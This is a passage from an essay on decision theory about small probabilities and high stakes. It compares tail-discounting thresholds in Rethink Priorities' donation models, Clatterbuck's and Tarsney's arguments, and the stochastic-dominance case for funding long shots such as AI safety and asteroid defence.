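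The option for rounding down is a form of tail discounting, which removes the best and worst results. Rethink Priorities gives thresholds of 0.5% and 0.2% as examples. Even 0.2% is 20 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, but it does not always rule out existential risk work. If the donor in the example thought this work 10 or 100 times more cost-effective, the whole budget could go to it under the 0.2% threshold.

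The software ranks outcomes by the difference a donation makes, not by how well the future goes. The distinction matters because human extinction may fall in the middle of a ranking of possible futures, as Kosonen argues, while preventing it is at the very top of a ranking of what a donation could achieve.

The software scores whole portfolios, but Rethink Priorities does not specify in its announcement whether the tails are cut from each cause's results or from the combined results. Either way, the software treats the causes as independent. Rethink Priorities warns against using it for several charities within one cause, whose results are probably related.

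### What the models assume about AI projects

Rethink Priorities released an earlier model in 2023 whose assumptions about AI are clearer. It simulates a project 150,000 times. In many simulations the money achieves nothing, because no catastrophe is coming or because one happens despite the project. In a few the project saves humanity, and in a few others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

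Under the default settings, an AI misalignment "megaproject" costing more than $8 billion had a 97.3% chance of having no effect. One user found that the megaproject made no difference in more than 99.6% of simulations. The second figure is probably higher because a project can lower the risk without changing the outcome of a particular simulation. A small misalignment project lowered existential risk by between 1 and 55 in a million.

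Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, thought these figures too low. Derek Shiller, one of the model's developers, replied that the technical problems might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or easy enough that someone would probably solve them without the donor.

Even with these odds, the AI projects ranked well on expected value. In one user's run, the small project averted about 1,700 DALYs per $1,000 and the megaproject about 1,600, compared with 714 for a campaign against caged hens and 21 for a health programme that just meets the cost-effectiveness bar of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The ranking is weak evidence, because the AI figures changed from run to run and Shiller advised users to trust the defaults very little.

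The simulations also impose an accidental threshold. If a project has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, only about one in 67 runs of 150,000 simulations will include a success. In the others, the project appears to have no chance. Rethink Priorities found that when it counted the distant future, its estimate of the expected value of existential risk work swung between positive and negative until it ran billions of simulations.

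### A one-sided threshold

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a successor called Donor Compass and a fund that uses the same model to divide donations among other funds. *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities' update on the first round of grants, reports that the fund distributed more than $700,000.

The new model's "upside skeptical" setting discounts only unlikely benefits. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives the rule. Results up to the 97.5th percentile count in full. Above that, a result at percentile *p* has the weight

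*e*^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (*p* − 97.5)).

The weight falls to 10% at percentile 98.25 and 1% at percentile 99, and the model sets it to zero from percentile 99.9. The gradual decline avoids a sudden jump at the threshold. But Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the 2.5% cut-off as a judgement call and says a different cut-off would have changed the results.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the setting matters to a donor with $10 million who cares about people now and in the far future but gives no weight to animals:

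| Fund | Score at full expected value | Score with unlikely benefits discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Ranking by full expected value sends all $10 million to biosecurity. Applying the discount moves all of it to GiveWell and drops AI to last place. GiveWell loses only about 1% of its score because its results vary much less.

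The rule removes nearly all the unlikely benefits and keeps every unlikely harm, so a negative score does not mean that a fund is more likely to do harm than good. The AI fund's score of −2.71 × 10³¹ implies an expected harm of at least about that size, so its expected benefit can exceed its expected harm by at most about 4%. A slightly more pessimistic estimate of backfiring would make the AI fund look harmful even to a donor who ignored no unlikely outcomes. For biosecurity, the expected benefit could be as much as 23 times the expected harm.

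The model evaluates each fund individually, applying the discount before it divides the budget. A larger budget lowers a fund's score through diminishing returns, but it can't make an improbable success likely enough to avoid the discount.

A donor may also be unsure whether to discount at all. Suppose she is 80% confident in the discounted scores and 20% confident in the full ones. If the money is split in proportion to her confidence, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity $2 million. If the model averages the scores instead, biosecurity gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is far more than 20,000. By the scores in the table, biosecurity would keep the whole sum until her confidence in the full scores fell to about 4.4%. Averaging lets enormous payoffs dominate even when the donor mostly believes in ignoring them.

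### One AI project and sixty

The following example applies both rules to the same work. Suppose an AI project costs $100 million. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, the project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Assume it also has a 1 in 25,000 chance of causing one, a figure invented for this example, and that 8 billion lives are at stake in both cases. The project then saves 480,000 lives in expectation, compared with 25,000 if the same money buys bed nets at $4,000 per life saved.

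Under the 2024 rule with a 0.5% threshold, the software removes the best 0.5% and the worst 0.5% of results. Success and disaster both fall within those ranges, so the project's calculated value is zero and the donor buys nets.

Now suppose a donor with $6 billion considers 60 such projects, all independent. The chance that at least one prevents a catastrophe is about 0.6%, and the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 0.24%. If the software cuts the tails from the combined results, it removes the best 0.5% of outcomes and leaves just under a 0.1% chance of success. That remaining chance is worth about 7.9 million lives, compared with 1.5 million for nets at the same price per life, so the donor now funds AI. If the software cuts the tails from each project first, it values every project at zero, and she still buys nets.

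| Method | One project | 60 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Full expected value | 480,000 lives | 29 million lives |
| 2024 rule, tails cut from each project | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 rule, tails cut from the combined results | 0 | 7.9 million lives |
| 2026 rule | −330,000 lives | −20 million lives |
| Bed nets for the same money | 25,000 lives | 1.5 million lives |

The 2026 rule rejects the work at either scale. The work is more than twice as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, but the rule counts all of the harm and almost none of the benefit. The 2024 rule has the opposite fault when applied to the pool. It counts some of the benefit but gives no weight to a 0.24% chance of killing everyone.

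Rethink Priorities defends the one-sided rule as protection against estimates inflated by speculative best cases. That is a fair reason to distrust a charity's optimistic forecast, but it gives little support for treating the chance of causing a catastrophe differently from the chance of preventing one here, since the first is at least as speculative as the second.

For the verdict to change under the 2024 rule, the pool also needs enough independent projects. With 50, it would still get no weight, and with 51 it would get a little. If all 60 depended on the same premise, and that premise had a probability below 0.5%, no budget would be large enough. Existing funds are far too small in any case. At a 10% risk, the Alignment Project's 1 in 28,000 chance is 140 times too small for the 0.5% threshold, and the chance from Coefficient Giving's $160 million is about 30 times too small.

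### Ignoring what nobody can measure

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, argues that donors may ignore some small probabilities because the evidence for them is weak. She distinguishes known chances from credences, which are degrees of belief that partly reflect ignorance about how the world works.

A fair roulette wheel has a known 18 in 38 chance of landing on red. If a gambler in an unfamiliar casino thinks the wheel is equally likely to be fair or rigged to land only on black, her credence in red is half that, or about 24%, although neither wheel has a 24% chance of landing on red. The tiny probabilities in the coin game are known chances, but Pascal's one-in-a-quadrillion estimate that the mugger will keep his promise is a credence, because Pascal has no record of how often such people do.

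Clatterbuck compares evidence to a ruler marked in centimetres, which can show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. If someone's evidence shows only that a probability lies within some range, she argues, rationality doesn't require their decisions to depend on finer differences within it. They may therefore treat 0.50001 as 0.5. For very improbable events the range often includes zero, so they may treat the probability as zero. Such an event may still matter a great deal, but they know too little about it to take it into account sensibly.

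Monton makes a similar point about the mugger. Someone who is considering handing over her wallet should also consider that a second mugger might come along with a better offer. If the second offer would be twice as large, she should keep her wallet when that offer is more than half as probable as the first. Nobody can judge such tiny probabilities that precisely.

This defence answers some of the usual complaints about thresholds. The quality of the evidence helps to set the cut-off, so the number is less arbitrary. The principles of rational choice also still hold below the cut-off, but people can no longer follow them. Someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is enough to justify rounding down. Clatterbuck also notes that if people always give some credence to a theory on which an event is impossible, the range of probabilities will always include zero, and the defence could permit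 them to ignore almost anything.

The defence doesn't justify ignoring a small probability that is well measured. The chance of dying in a mile of driving is about 1 in 500 million, and safety researchers know it fairly well because they can count deaths over billions of miles. A driver therefore can't ignore it for lack of evidence, and she has a reason to wear a seat belt even on her last trip. That is an advantage over a fixed threshold. However, the odds in the coin game are known exactly, so the defence gives no reason to ignore its rarest and largest prizes either. Clatterbuck leaves open whether people may round down known chances, so someone who relies only on her argument is still exposed to fanaticism whenever the odds are clear.

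Ignoring only badly measured chances can also favour the less likely of two good outcomes. By Kosonen's figures, $10,000 has a 1 in 33 quadrillion chance of preventing extinction if spent on detecting asteroids and a 1 in 10 billion chance if spent on AI safety. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth, whereas the AI figure depends on Greaves and MacAskill's judgement. A donor following this rule might have to count the asteroid donation but could ignore the AI one, although the AI donation's estimated chance is about three million times higher.

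Pooling grants also doesn't help a donor who rounds down for this reason. Safety researchers can estimate the risk of a single car trip from records of many trips, but nobody has observed a long series of potential AI catastrophes, some of which research prevented. The 1 in 28,000 chance for the Alignment Project and the 1 in 1.7 million chance for its average grant come from the same guess, multiplied by different budgets, so if the evidence is too weak to show that the grant's chance is above zero, it is also too weak to show this for the fund.

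Clatterbuck thinks the asteroid defences are the hardest case for her view. Suppose an operator knows only that a missile's chance of success is between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rounding down to zero seems reckless, since wasting a missile is far less bad than losing the Earth. Clatterbuck replies that when the stakes are this unequal, a person may choose a higher figure from the range and act on it. Rounding down is easier to defend if there are many remote possibilities on both sides, such as a terrorist stealing the missile to steer the asteroid towards Earth.

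The reply saves the operator, but it weakens the defence against fanaticism. A mugger can make the stakes as lopsided as he likes by promising more, and Pascal may then round down only if paying carries an equally remote danger, such as missing a better offer. Alignment research plausibly carries such a danger, because it might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Clatterbuck warns donors not to count the chance that a project averts an AI catastrophe while ignoring the chance that it hastens one. That is good advice, but a donor could follow it by estimating both chances, without rounding either to zero.

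The software follows Clatterbuck's argument only loosely. It cuts the same percentage from every cause, whether the estimates come from clinical trials or from guesswork. Under the 0.5% rule, it would drop a health project's well-measured 1 in 1,000 chance of a huge success, although her argument gives no reason to ignore that chance.

### A threshold of 5% for beliefs

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a much higher threshold, around 5%, that applies only to credences. Its author accepts small probabilities that come from statistics, such as the chance of an asteroid strike, but cannot feel any difference between beliefs less than five percentage points apart, and doubts that most other people can. The author would therefore have to give the claim of Pascal's mugger a credence of either 0% or 5%, and would choose 0%.

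This may describe how confidence feels, but people can reason with probabilities they can't feel. Someone with a 10% credence in each of four independent claims should have a 1 in 10,000 credence that all four are true, even if that feels the same as zero to her. Literally rounding to the nearest 5% would also turn a 3% chance into 5%, overstating it by two-thirds.

Rethink Priorities has used 5% for a different purpose, to set a moderate level of risk aversion. Laura Duffy, one of its researchers, based this level on a Twitter poll she ran about giving up a certain rescue of 10 people for a chance to save 1,000. Rethink Priorities reports that about a third of the risk-averse respondents would take the gamble only if the chance was above 5%, although expected value requires only 1%. The poll shows that some people want better odds than expected value requires, but not that they would treat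 a 4% chance as zero whatever the stakes.

The effect of a 5% threshold on alignment grants depends on which probability it applies to. The first two rows below use invented success probabilities from earlier examples, and all the rows except the megaproject's assume a 10% risk of catastrophe:

| Work | Success probability | Difference-making probability |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for detecting deception | 10%, passes | 1 in 1 million, fails |
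| One speculative project | 2%, fails | At most 0.2%, fails |
| 60 independent projects like it | 70% that at least one succeeds, passes | At most 7%, could pass |
| Rethink Priorities' $8 billion megaproject | At most 2.7%, fails | Below 0.4%, fails |

Applied to success probability, the threshold would admit ordinary research with a fair chance of working and exclude more speculative projects unless a funder pooled them. The pool's 7% assumes that any technical success would prevent the catastrophe. If the estimate also includes the earlier 1 in 20 chance that results arrive in time and developers use them, the pool falls below the threshold too.

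Almost no grant or fund would reach a 5% threshold for difference-making probability. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, a grant or fund would have to remove half of that risk to have a 5% chance of preventing one, which would cost $50 billion at Greaves and MacAskill's rate. If the risk is 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers, only research that was certain to remove all of it would reach the threshold.

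## A long shot in a world that is already uncertain

A donor can rank her options by how well the whole world turns out, rather than by the difference each grant makes. How well the world turns out also depends on things she can't affect, such as how much animals suffered before humans existed and whether anyone lives in distant galaxies. She is equally unsure of these things whatever she funds, but the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that this uncertainty often obliges people to take long shots, even if they reject maximising expected value.

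### Better odds at every level

The argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. An earlier paper, Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), illustrates this with two tickets for a single coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails. The Heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but the Tails ticket dominates it because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the Tails ticket can pay $2.

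Hardly any decision theorist thinks it rational to choose a dominated option. For any prize, the Tails ticket is at least as likely as the Heads ticket to pay that much or more. Expected value theory rules out dominated options, and so do theories that cap value but still value unequal outcomes differently. Tail discounting does too, if full expected value breaks the ties. Naive discounting does not, which is why it led Kosonen's ticket buyer to choose the worse ticket.

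On its own, the principle rarely settles whether to take a long shot. For example, a 1 in 500 chance of gaining 1,000 has an expected value of 2, compared with 1 for a sure gain of 1. But the long shot has only a 0.2% chance of yielding at least 1, so it does not dominate the sure gain.

Now add background value, meaning the value of everything the choice doesn't affect. Suppose it follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at the centre and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale, *b*, sets the width, and half the probability lies within about 0.69*b* of the centre. The table puts the centre at zero and shows how much each option adds to the chance that the world's total value reaches a given level:

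| Scale | Total value of at least | Added by the sure gain | Added by the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −10,000 | 1.8 in 100,000 | 3.5 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 5.0 in 100,000 | 9.5 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.8 in 100,000 | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 100 | −100 | 183 in 100,000 | 37 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 498 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.02 in 100,000 | 100 in 100,000 |

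At a scale of 10,000, the long shot adds about twice as much as the sure gain to the chance of reaching any given total, so it dominates. At a scale of 100, the sure gain is better for reaching low and medium totals and the long shot is better for reaching high ones, so neither dominates.

The sure gain lifts the total to a given level only if the background falls short of that level by 1 unit or less. The long shot does so if it pays off and the background falls short by 1,000 units or less. When the scale is 10,000, probability is spread almost evenly over any 1,000 units, so the 1,000-unit band holds nearly 1,000 times as much probability as the 1-unit band. Since the long shot pays off only once in 500 times, it is nearly twice as likely as the sure gain to lift the total to that level. When the scale is 100, probability falls so quickly far below the centre that a 1,000-unit band there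 holds only about 100 times as much probability as its top unit. For levels in that range, the long shot is only about a fifth as likely as the sure gain to lift the total to the level.

For a chance *p* of a prize *V*, the long shot dominates a sure gain of 1 if

*p*(1 − *e*^(−*V*/*b*)) ≥ 1 − *e*^(−1/*b*).

With a scale of 10,000, the left side is 0.00019 and the right side is 0.00010. With a scale of 100, they are 0.0020 and 0.00995. The long shot starts to dominate at a scale of about 630.

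The conclusion still sounds odd, because it makes a choice here depend on uncertainty about distant galaxies. Tarsney tries to remove the oddness with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being there will ever be. He can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500, and either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, probably thousands, to whatever he gets. The 100 years no longer guarantee him a decent life, so he can't choose them for that reason. Whatever total he hopes to reach, the gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching it.

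### Where the agreement ends

If the background is much wider than the prize, the condition reduces to almost exactly *pV* ≥ 1, which is the expected value rule. If the prize is much larger than the scale, making it larger still has practically no effect, and the condition becomes *p* ≥ 1/*b*, near enough. With a scale of 10,000, these are the chances at which each rule starts to require the long shot:

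| Prize | Expected value | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 952 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 |

A cautious donor and a bold one must both take a 1 in 900 chance of 1,000 if they respect dominance. They can still disagree about a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁵, because dominance allows either choice, although expected value requires them to take it. Zhao's argument for bringing risk-averse people to expected value depends on a long series of decisions, whereas Tarsney's result applies to a one-off choice.

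The limit of 1 in 10,000 resembles Buffon's threshold but differs from it in three ways. A donor may still take a long shot that falls below the limit. The limit also depends on what she would give up, so if the sure gain were 2, it would be 1 in 5,000. Tarsney notes that it applies to improbable outcomes taken together, so splitting them into more specific outcomes makes no difference.

The long shot may also do harm. In one of Tarsney's examples, an act has a 50% chance of causing one death and some chance of saving two people. The background uncertainty is fairly narrow, with a 95% chance that the background value lies within 500 lives of its centre. Expected value favours the act if the chance of saving two people is above 25%, and dominance requires the act if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the act might save 2,000 people instead, the threshold is 0.025% for expected value and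 about 0.3% for dominance, which is 12 times as high.

The forum post *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* notes that people sometimes cite their preference for sure gains as a reason to avoid speculative research. Tarsney's result undermines that reason when the research is moderately speculative, provided that the donor cares about the total value of the world and the background uncertainty has the right shape.

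### What the background has to be like

For the long shot to dominate, the tails of the background distribution must not thin out faster than those of a Laplace distribution. A normal distribution (the bell curve) doesn't meet this condition. If its standard deviation is 10,000, the sure gain of 1 is better than the 1 in 500 chance of 1,000 at avoiding totals more than about 16 standard deviations below the average, so the long shot no longer dominates. But the chance of a total that low is less than 1 in 10⁵⁶, so this would be a strange reason to prefer the sure gain, especially for someone who ignores small probabilities.

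Tarsney gives several reasons to expect thick tails. One is that astronomers know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, so the number of beings in it could be far larger than anyone's best guess. A more general one is that someone who is unsure which distribution is right, and gives any credence to one with thick tails, ends up with thick tails overall, because the thin-tailed distributions contribute almost nothing far from the centre.

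The background must also be wide. The 2019 paper suggests a billion lives as a cautious minimum. In the book, Tarsney considers only creatures that have already lived on Earth. Nobody knows within several billion how many humans there have been, or whether the average animal's life was good or bad. Including animals makes the background much wider, by an amount that depends on how much their welfare counts. Tarsney assumes that the average vertebrate matters at least a ten-thousandth as much as a human.

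The requirement most likely to fail for alignment research is independence, meaning that the background does not vary with the donor's choice or with whether her long shot pays off. Suppose alignment is either easy for every civilisation in the universe or hard for all of them. If it is easy, a grant is more likely to succeed, but distant civilisations are also more likely to have survived, and the background is already good. The grant would pay off mainly in worlds where the total would have been high anyway. It would do less to prevent a low total, and a sure gain might be better for that purpose.

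The result also assumes that the values of separate lives add up to a total. If the universe is infinite, there may be no such total, and Tarsney leaves that problem largely open. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that the evidence plausibly supports a distribution for the value of humanity's future with tails so thick that it has no defined expected value. A donor who relies on expected value alone then cannot rank any real option above another. Dominance can still rank some of them, because it compares only the chances of reaching each level of value.

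Finally, the result does not affect a donor who cares only about the difference she makes. She does not change what happened in ancient forests or distant galaxies, so she has no background uncertainty to add. Rethink Priorities' software ranks donations this way, by the difference they make. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks such a donor should care instead about how well things turn out overall.

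### Bed nets again

Shivani can give $10,000 to bed nets and save about 2.5 lives, or give it to AI safety. Her chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 10 billion if the risk is 0.1%, and 1 in 100 million if the risk is 10%. The table shows the chance she would need for AI safety to dominate, using Laplace backgrounds measured in human lives:

| Scale of the background | If only the 8 billion people now alive count | If 10¹⁴ future people count |
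|---|---|---|
| 1 billion lives | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 400 million |
| 1 trillion lives | 1 in 3.2 billion | 1 in 400 billion |

At a 10% risk, AI safety dominates in all four cases. At a 0.1% risk, it dominates only if the background is the wider one and she counts future people. Her chance is far below Buffon's threshold at both risks, yet in most of these combinations refusing the long shot would mean choosing an option that is worse at every level.

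Tarsney makes a similar comparison for $3,500, about what the best health charities spend to save one life. On a cautious estimate, the risk of human extinction by 2100 is 1%, a tenth of that risk comes from biotechnology, and spending $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the biotechnology risk. The $3,500 would then have about a 1 in 7 trillion chance of preventing extinction. On a more optimistic estimate, spending $100 billion would lower the total risk by one percentage point, and the chance would be about 1 in 3 billion.

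Both figures have to be lowered further, because humanity might survive this century and still not have a vast future. Tarsney allows at least a 1 in 100 chance that humanity would achieve most of its potential if it survives. This leaves a chance of about 1 in 700 trillion on the cautious estimate and 1 in 300 billion on the optimistic one. The chance needed for dominance lies between them. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would very probably favour reducing extinction risk, since even a 1% credence in the optimistic estimate would be enough.

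This argument is more modest than the usual one from expected value. Critics of the usual argument point out that humanity could survive this century and die out in the next. A defender can reply that even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of 10⁵² future lives is worth 10³⁴ lives in expectation. That reply doesn't help show dominance, because once a payoff is much larger than the background's scale, increasing it further makes no difference. A defender of dominance has to show that the long shot's probability is high enough, and can't make up for a lower probability by imagining a bigger future.

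Tarsney also describes a case where people remain free to refuse precautions. At any moment, you might be carrying, without symptoms, a new germ that will wipe out humanity if you pass it on. If the future is valuable enough, maximizing expected value could require you to wear full protective equipment to work every day and never visit a restaurant. Dominance probably does not require this, because the precautions reduce the risk by too little to justify the burden, however large the stakes are.

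### The same verdict for a grant and a fund

Ranking whole worlds largely removes the problem of choosing a unit of evaluation. If the sure gain is small compared with the background and the prize is large, dominance depends on the probability of winning the prize divided by the number of lives the donor gives up. With a background scale of 1 billion lives, that ratio must be at least one in a billion.

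At a 10% risk, Shivani gives up 2.5 lives for a 1 in 100 million chance. For the Alignment Project's average grant, the trade is 150 lives for a 1 in 1.7 million chance, and for the whole fund it is 9,000 lives for a 1 in 28,000 chance. The chance gained per life given up is about four in a billion in all three cases, so they all pass, although only the fund would meet a threshold of one in a million.

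The rates will differ if the effects of grants are not proportional to their cost. An eleventh project that depends on the same doubtful premise as the first ten adds little to the chance of success, so it may reasonably fail the test even if the first project passed. A project with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success is also far below the required rate, and including it in a good fund doesn't make it compulsory.

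The asteroid operators also pass this test. When everyone else launches, one more launch has a 1 in 3 million chance of saving 8 billion people. The same money could instead buy bed nets that save 2.5 lives, and the chance is over 100 times what dominance requires to justify that sacrifice. So each operator has a reason to launch that does not depend on what the group can do.

The size of a decision matters again once it is comparable to the scale of the background uncertainty. If that scale is a billion lives, a sure gain of a billion lives would be large enough to matter, but no funder of alignment research has an alternative that good.

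### Arguments for fanaticism

Dominance does not settle the more extreme long shots, so a donor could still ignore very small chances below its limit. The spectrum argument is meant to show that she should not. It starts with the certainty of saving 1,000 people. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 seems better. Each further step lowers the chance by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of people by ten. These steps seem to be improvements too, and the later ones look no worse than the earlier ones. After 1,375 steps, the chance is below one in a million. If each step is an improvement, and if "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the last gamble is better than the certainty of saving 1,000 people.

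A tail discounter with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would accept the first 916 steps and refuse the next one, even if it multiplied the number of people by a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it lets people turn down a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk. In their paradox, the alternatives to fanaticism are timidity and denying that "better than" is transitive. Tarsney thinks the argument weakens the intuitive case against fanaticism but doesn't establish fanaticism, since opponents of fanaticism can reject one of the steps.

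Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism uses background uncertainty. Suppose a donor prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million. If the value of the rest of the universe has a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1 billion lives, the long shot dominates, so she must choose it while she is uncertain. Now suppose she could learn the exact value of the rest of the universe. If that value makes no difference to her preference, she would go back to saving one life whatever she learned, so she would know in advance that learning it would change her mind. If it does make a difference, she might have to study how happy people were in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help today. Wilkinson finds both results harder to accept than fanaticism.

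Tarsney accepts that the rest of the universe can matter, and gives a case where it seems to. A black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two spaceships. The first ship works only if one theory of physics is true, the second works only if a rival theory is true, and the theories are equally likely. If the first theory is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, but if the second is true, humans are probably alone. No individual has a better prospect with one ship than with the other. Even so, it seems reasonable to build the second ship, because that makes intelligent life more likely to survive somewhere.

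This is a good reply to anyone who says that distant lives can never matter to a choice, because whether other civilisations exist determines whether the loss of humanity would leave the universe empty. It is less helpful with ancient Egypt, because how happy the Egyptians were has no such bearing on anything at stake now.

### Fanatics have problems too

The philosopher Jacob Barrett (2022) defends the moderate view in *In Defence of Moderation*. Barrett argues that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate theories, and that the others raise problems that fanatics also face.

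One of Tarsney's cases supports the second part of this reply. It uses the coin game that worried Bernoulli, with prizes in units of value. In this simplified version, a fanatic chooses between two games based on the same tosses. The generous game pays 2ⁿ + 2 units and the plain game pays 2ⁿ + 1, where *n* is the number of tosses. If she picks the generous game, she may later exchange her winnings for a new game that pays 2ⁿ.

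With no cap on value, the fresh game has infinite expected value, so she would exchange any winnings for it. She foresees this, so choosing the generous game amounts to choosing the fresh one, which is worse than the plain game. She therefore picks the plain game and gets one unit less than she could have had, however the coin lands. Tarsney takes this as strong evidence that full fanaticism is irrational, but allows that a fanatic could blame the infinite game instead. Discounters lack that defence, because Kosonen showed that they lose money in finite games.

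### A circle with four states

Barrett's reply defends a moderate view, but Tarsney's 2023 paper shows that such a view cannot fully reject fanaticism. Someone who fully rejected it would prefer some sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability, whatever the outcomes and their initial probabilities. The condition about initial probabilities matters because real funders reduce a risk from, say, 10% to slightly less. Tail discounting does not meet this condition, since it can count such a reduction in full.

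To keep the table small, suppose a donor treats a 25% shift in probability as too small to outweigh a sure gain of one unit. There are four equally likely states, and the numbers show how good the outcome is in each:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

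Each option after A adds one unit in every state and then takes five units away in a single state. The donor ignores the loss because it has only a 25% probability, so she prefers each option to the one above it and ends up with E, even though A is better in every state. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the same construction needs 10,000 states and a loss of 10,001 units at each step.

The proof assumes only that preferences do not run in a circle, that getting a better outcome for sure is preferable to getting a worse one for sure, and that it is always possible to make an outcome better. Kosonen's three charities and Cibinel's dilemma point to the same difficulty, but Tarsney's proof covers every theory that fully rejects fanaticism, whether or not it uses a threshold.

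Tarsney concedes that the circles can be very long. Someone who ignores differences below 1 in 10¹⁵ may have no circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, which is too long for anyone to exploit. But the circles can be much shorter for a funder who ignores everything below her threshold and counts everything above it in full. The foundation that divided $100 million between AI safety and bed nets went in a circle with only three options.

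### What rationality permits

Tarsney concludes that full fanaticism and its complete rejection are both irrational, but that a wide range of attitudes in between is rationally permissible. A donor may place an upper limit on how much any outcome can count, as long as better outcomes always count for more. She may also have no settled preference between some sure gains and some long shots, but then she has to keep each choice consistent with her earlier ones. If she were offered the options in the table one after another, she could move from A to B, then to C and D, but she would have to refuse E because she could have kept A.

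Philosophers dispute whether such unsettled preferences are rational. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, a forthcoming paper that Tarsney co-wrote, argues against them. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that dominance can still guide someone with unsettled preferences. Suppose she can't rank two prizes, and a coin toss decides which prize goes in which of two closed boxes. If one box also contains a dollar, then according to dominance she should take that box, and Francis and Gustafsson defend this verdict.

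On the permissive view, a funder must prefer a grant that dominates the alternative, however small its chance of making a difference. If the grant does not dominate, she may refuse it without making a mistake, and another funder with the same evidence may accept it. She could use a probability threshold as a personal policy in these cases, provided that it never leads her to choose a dominated option or makes her preferences cyclic.
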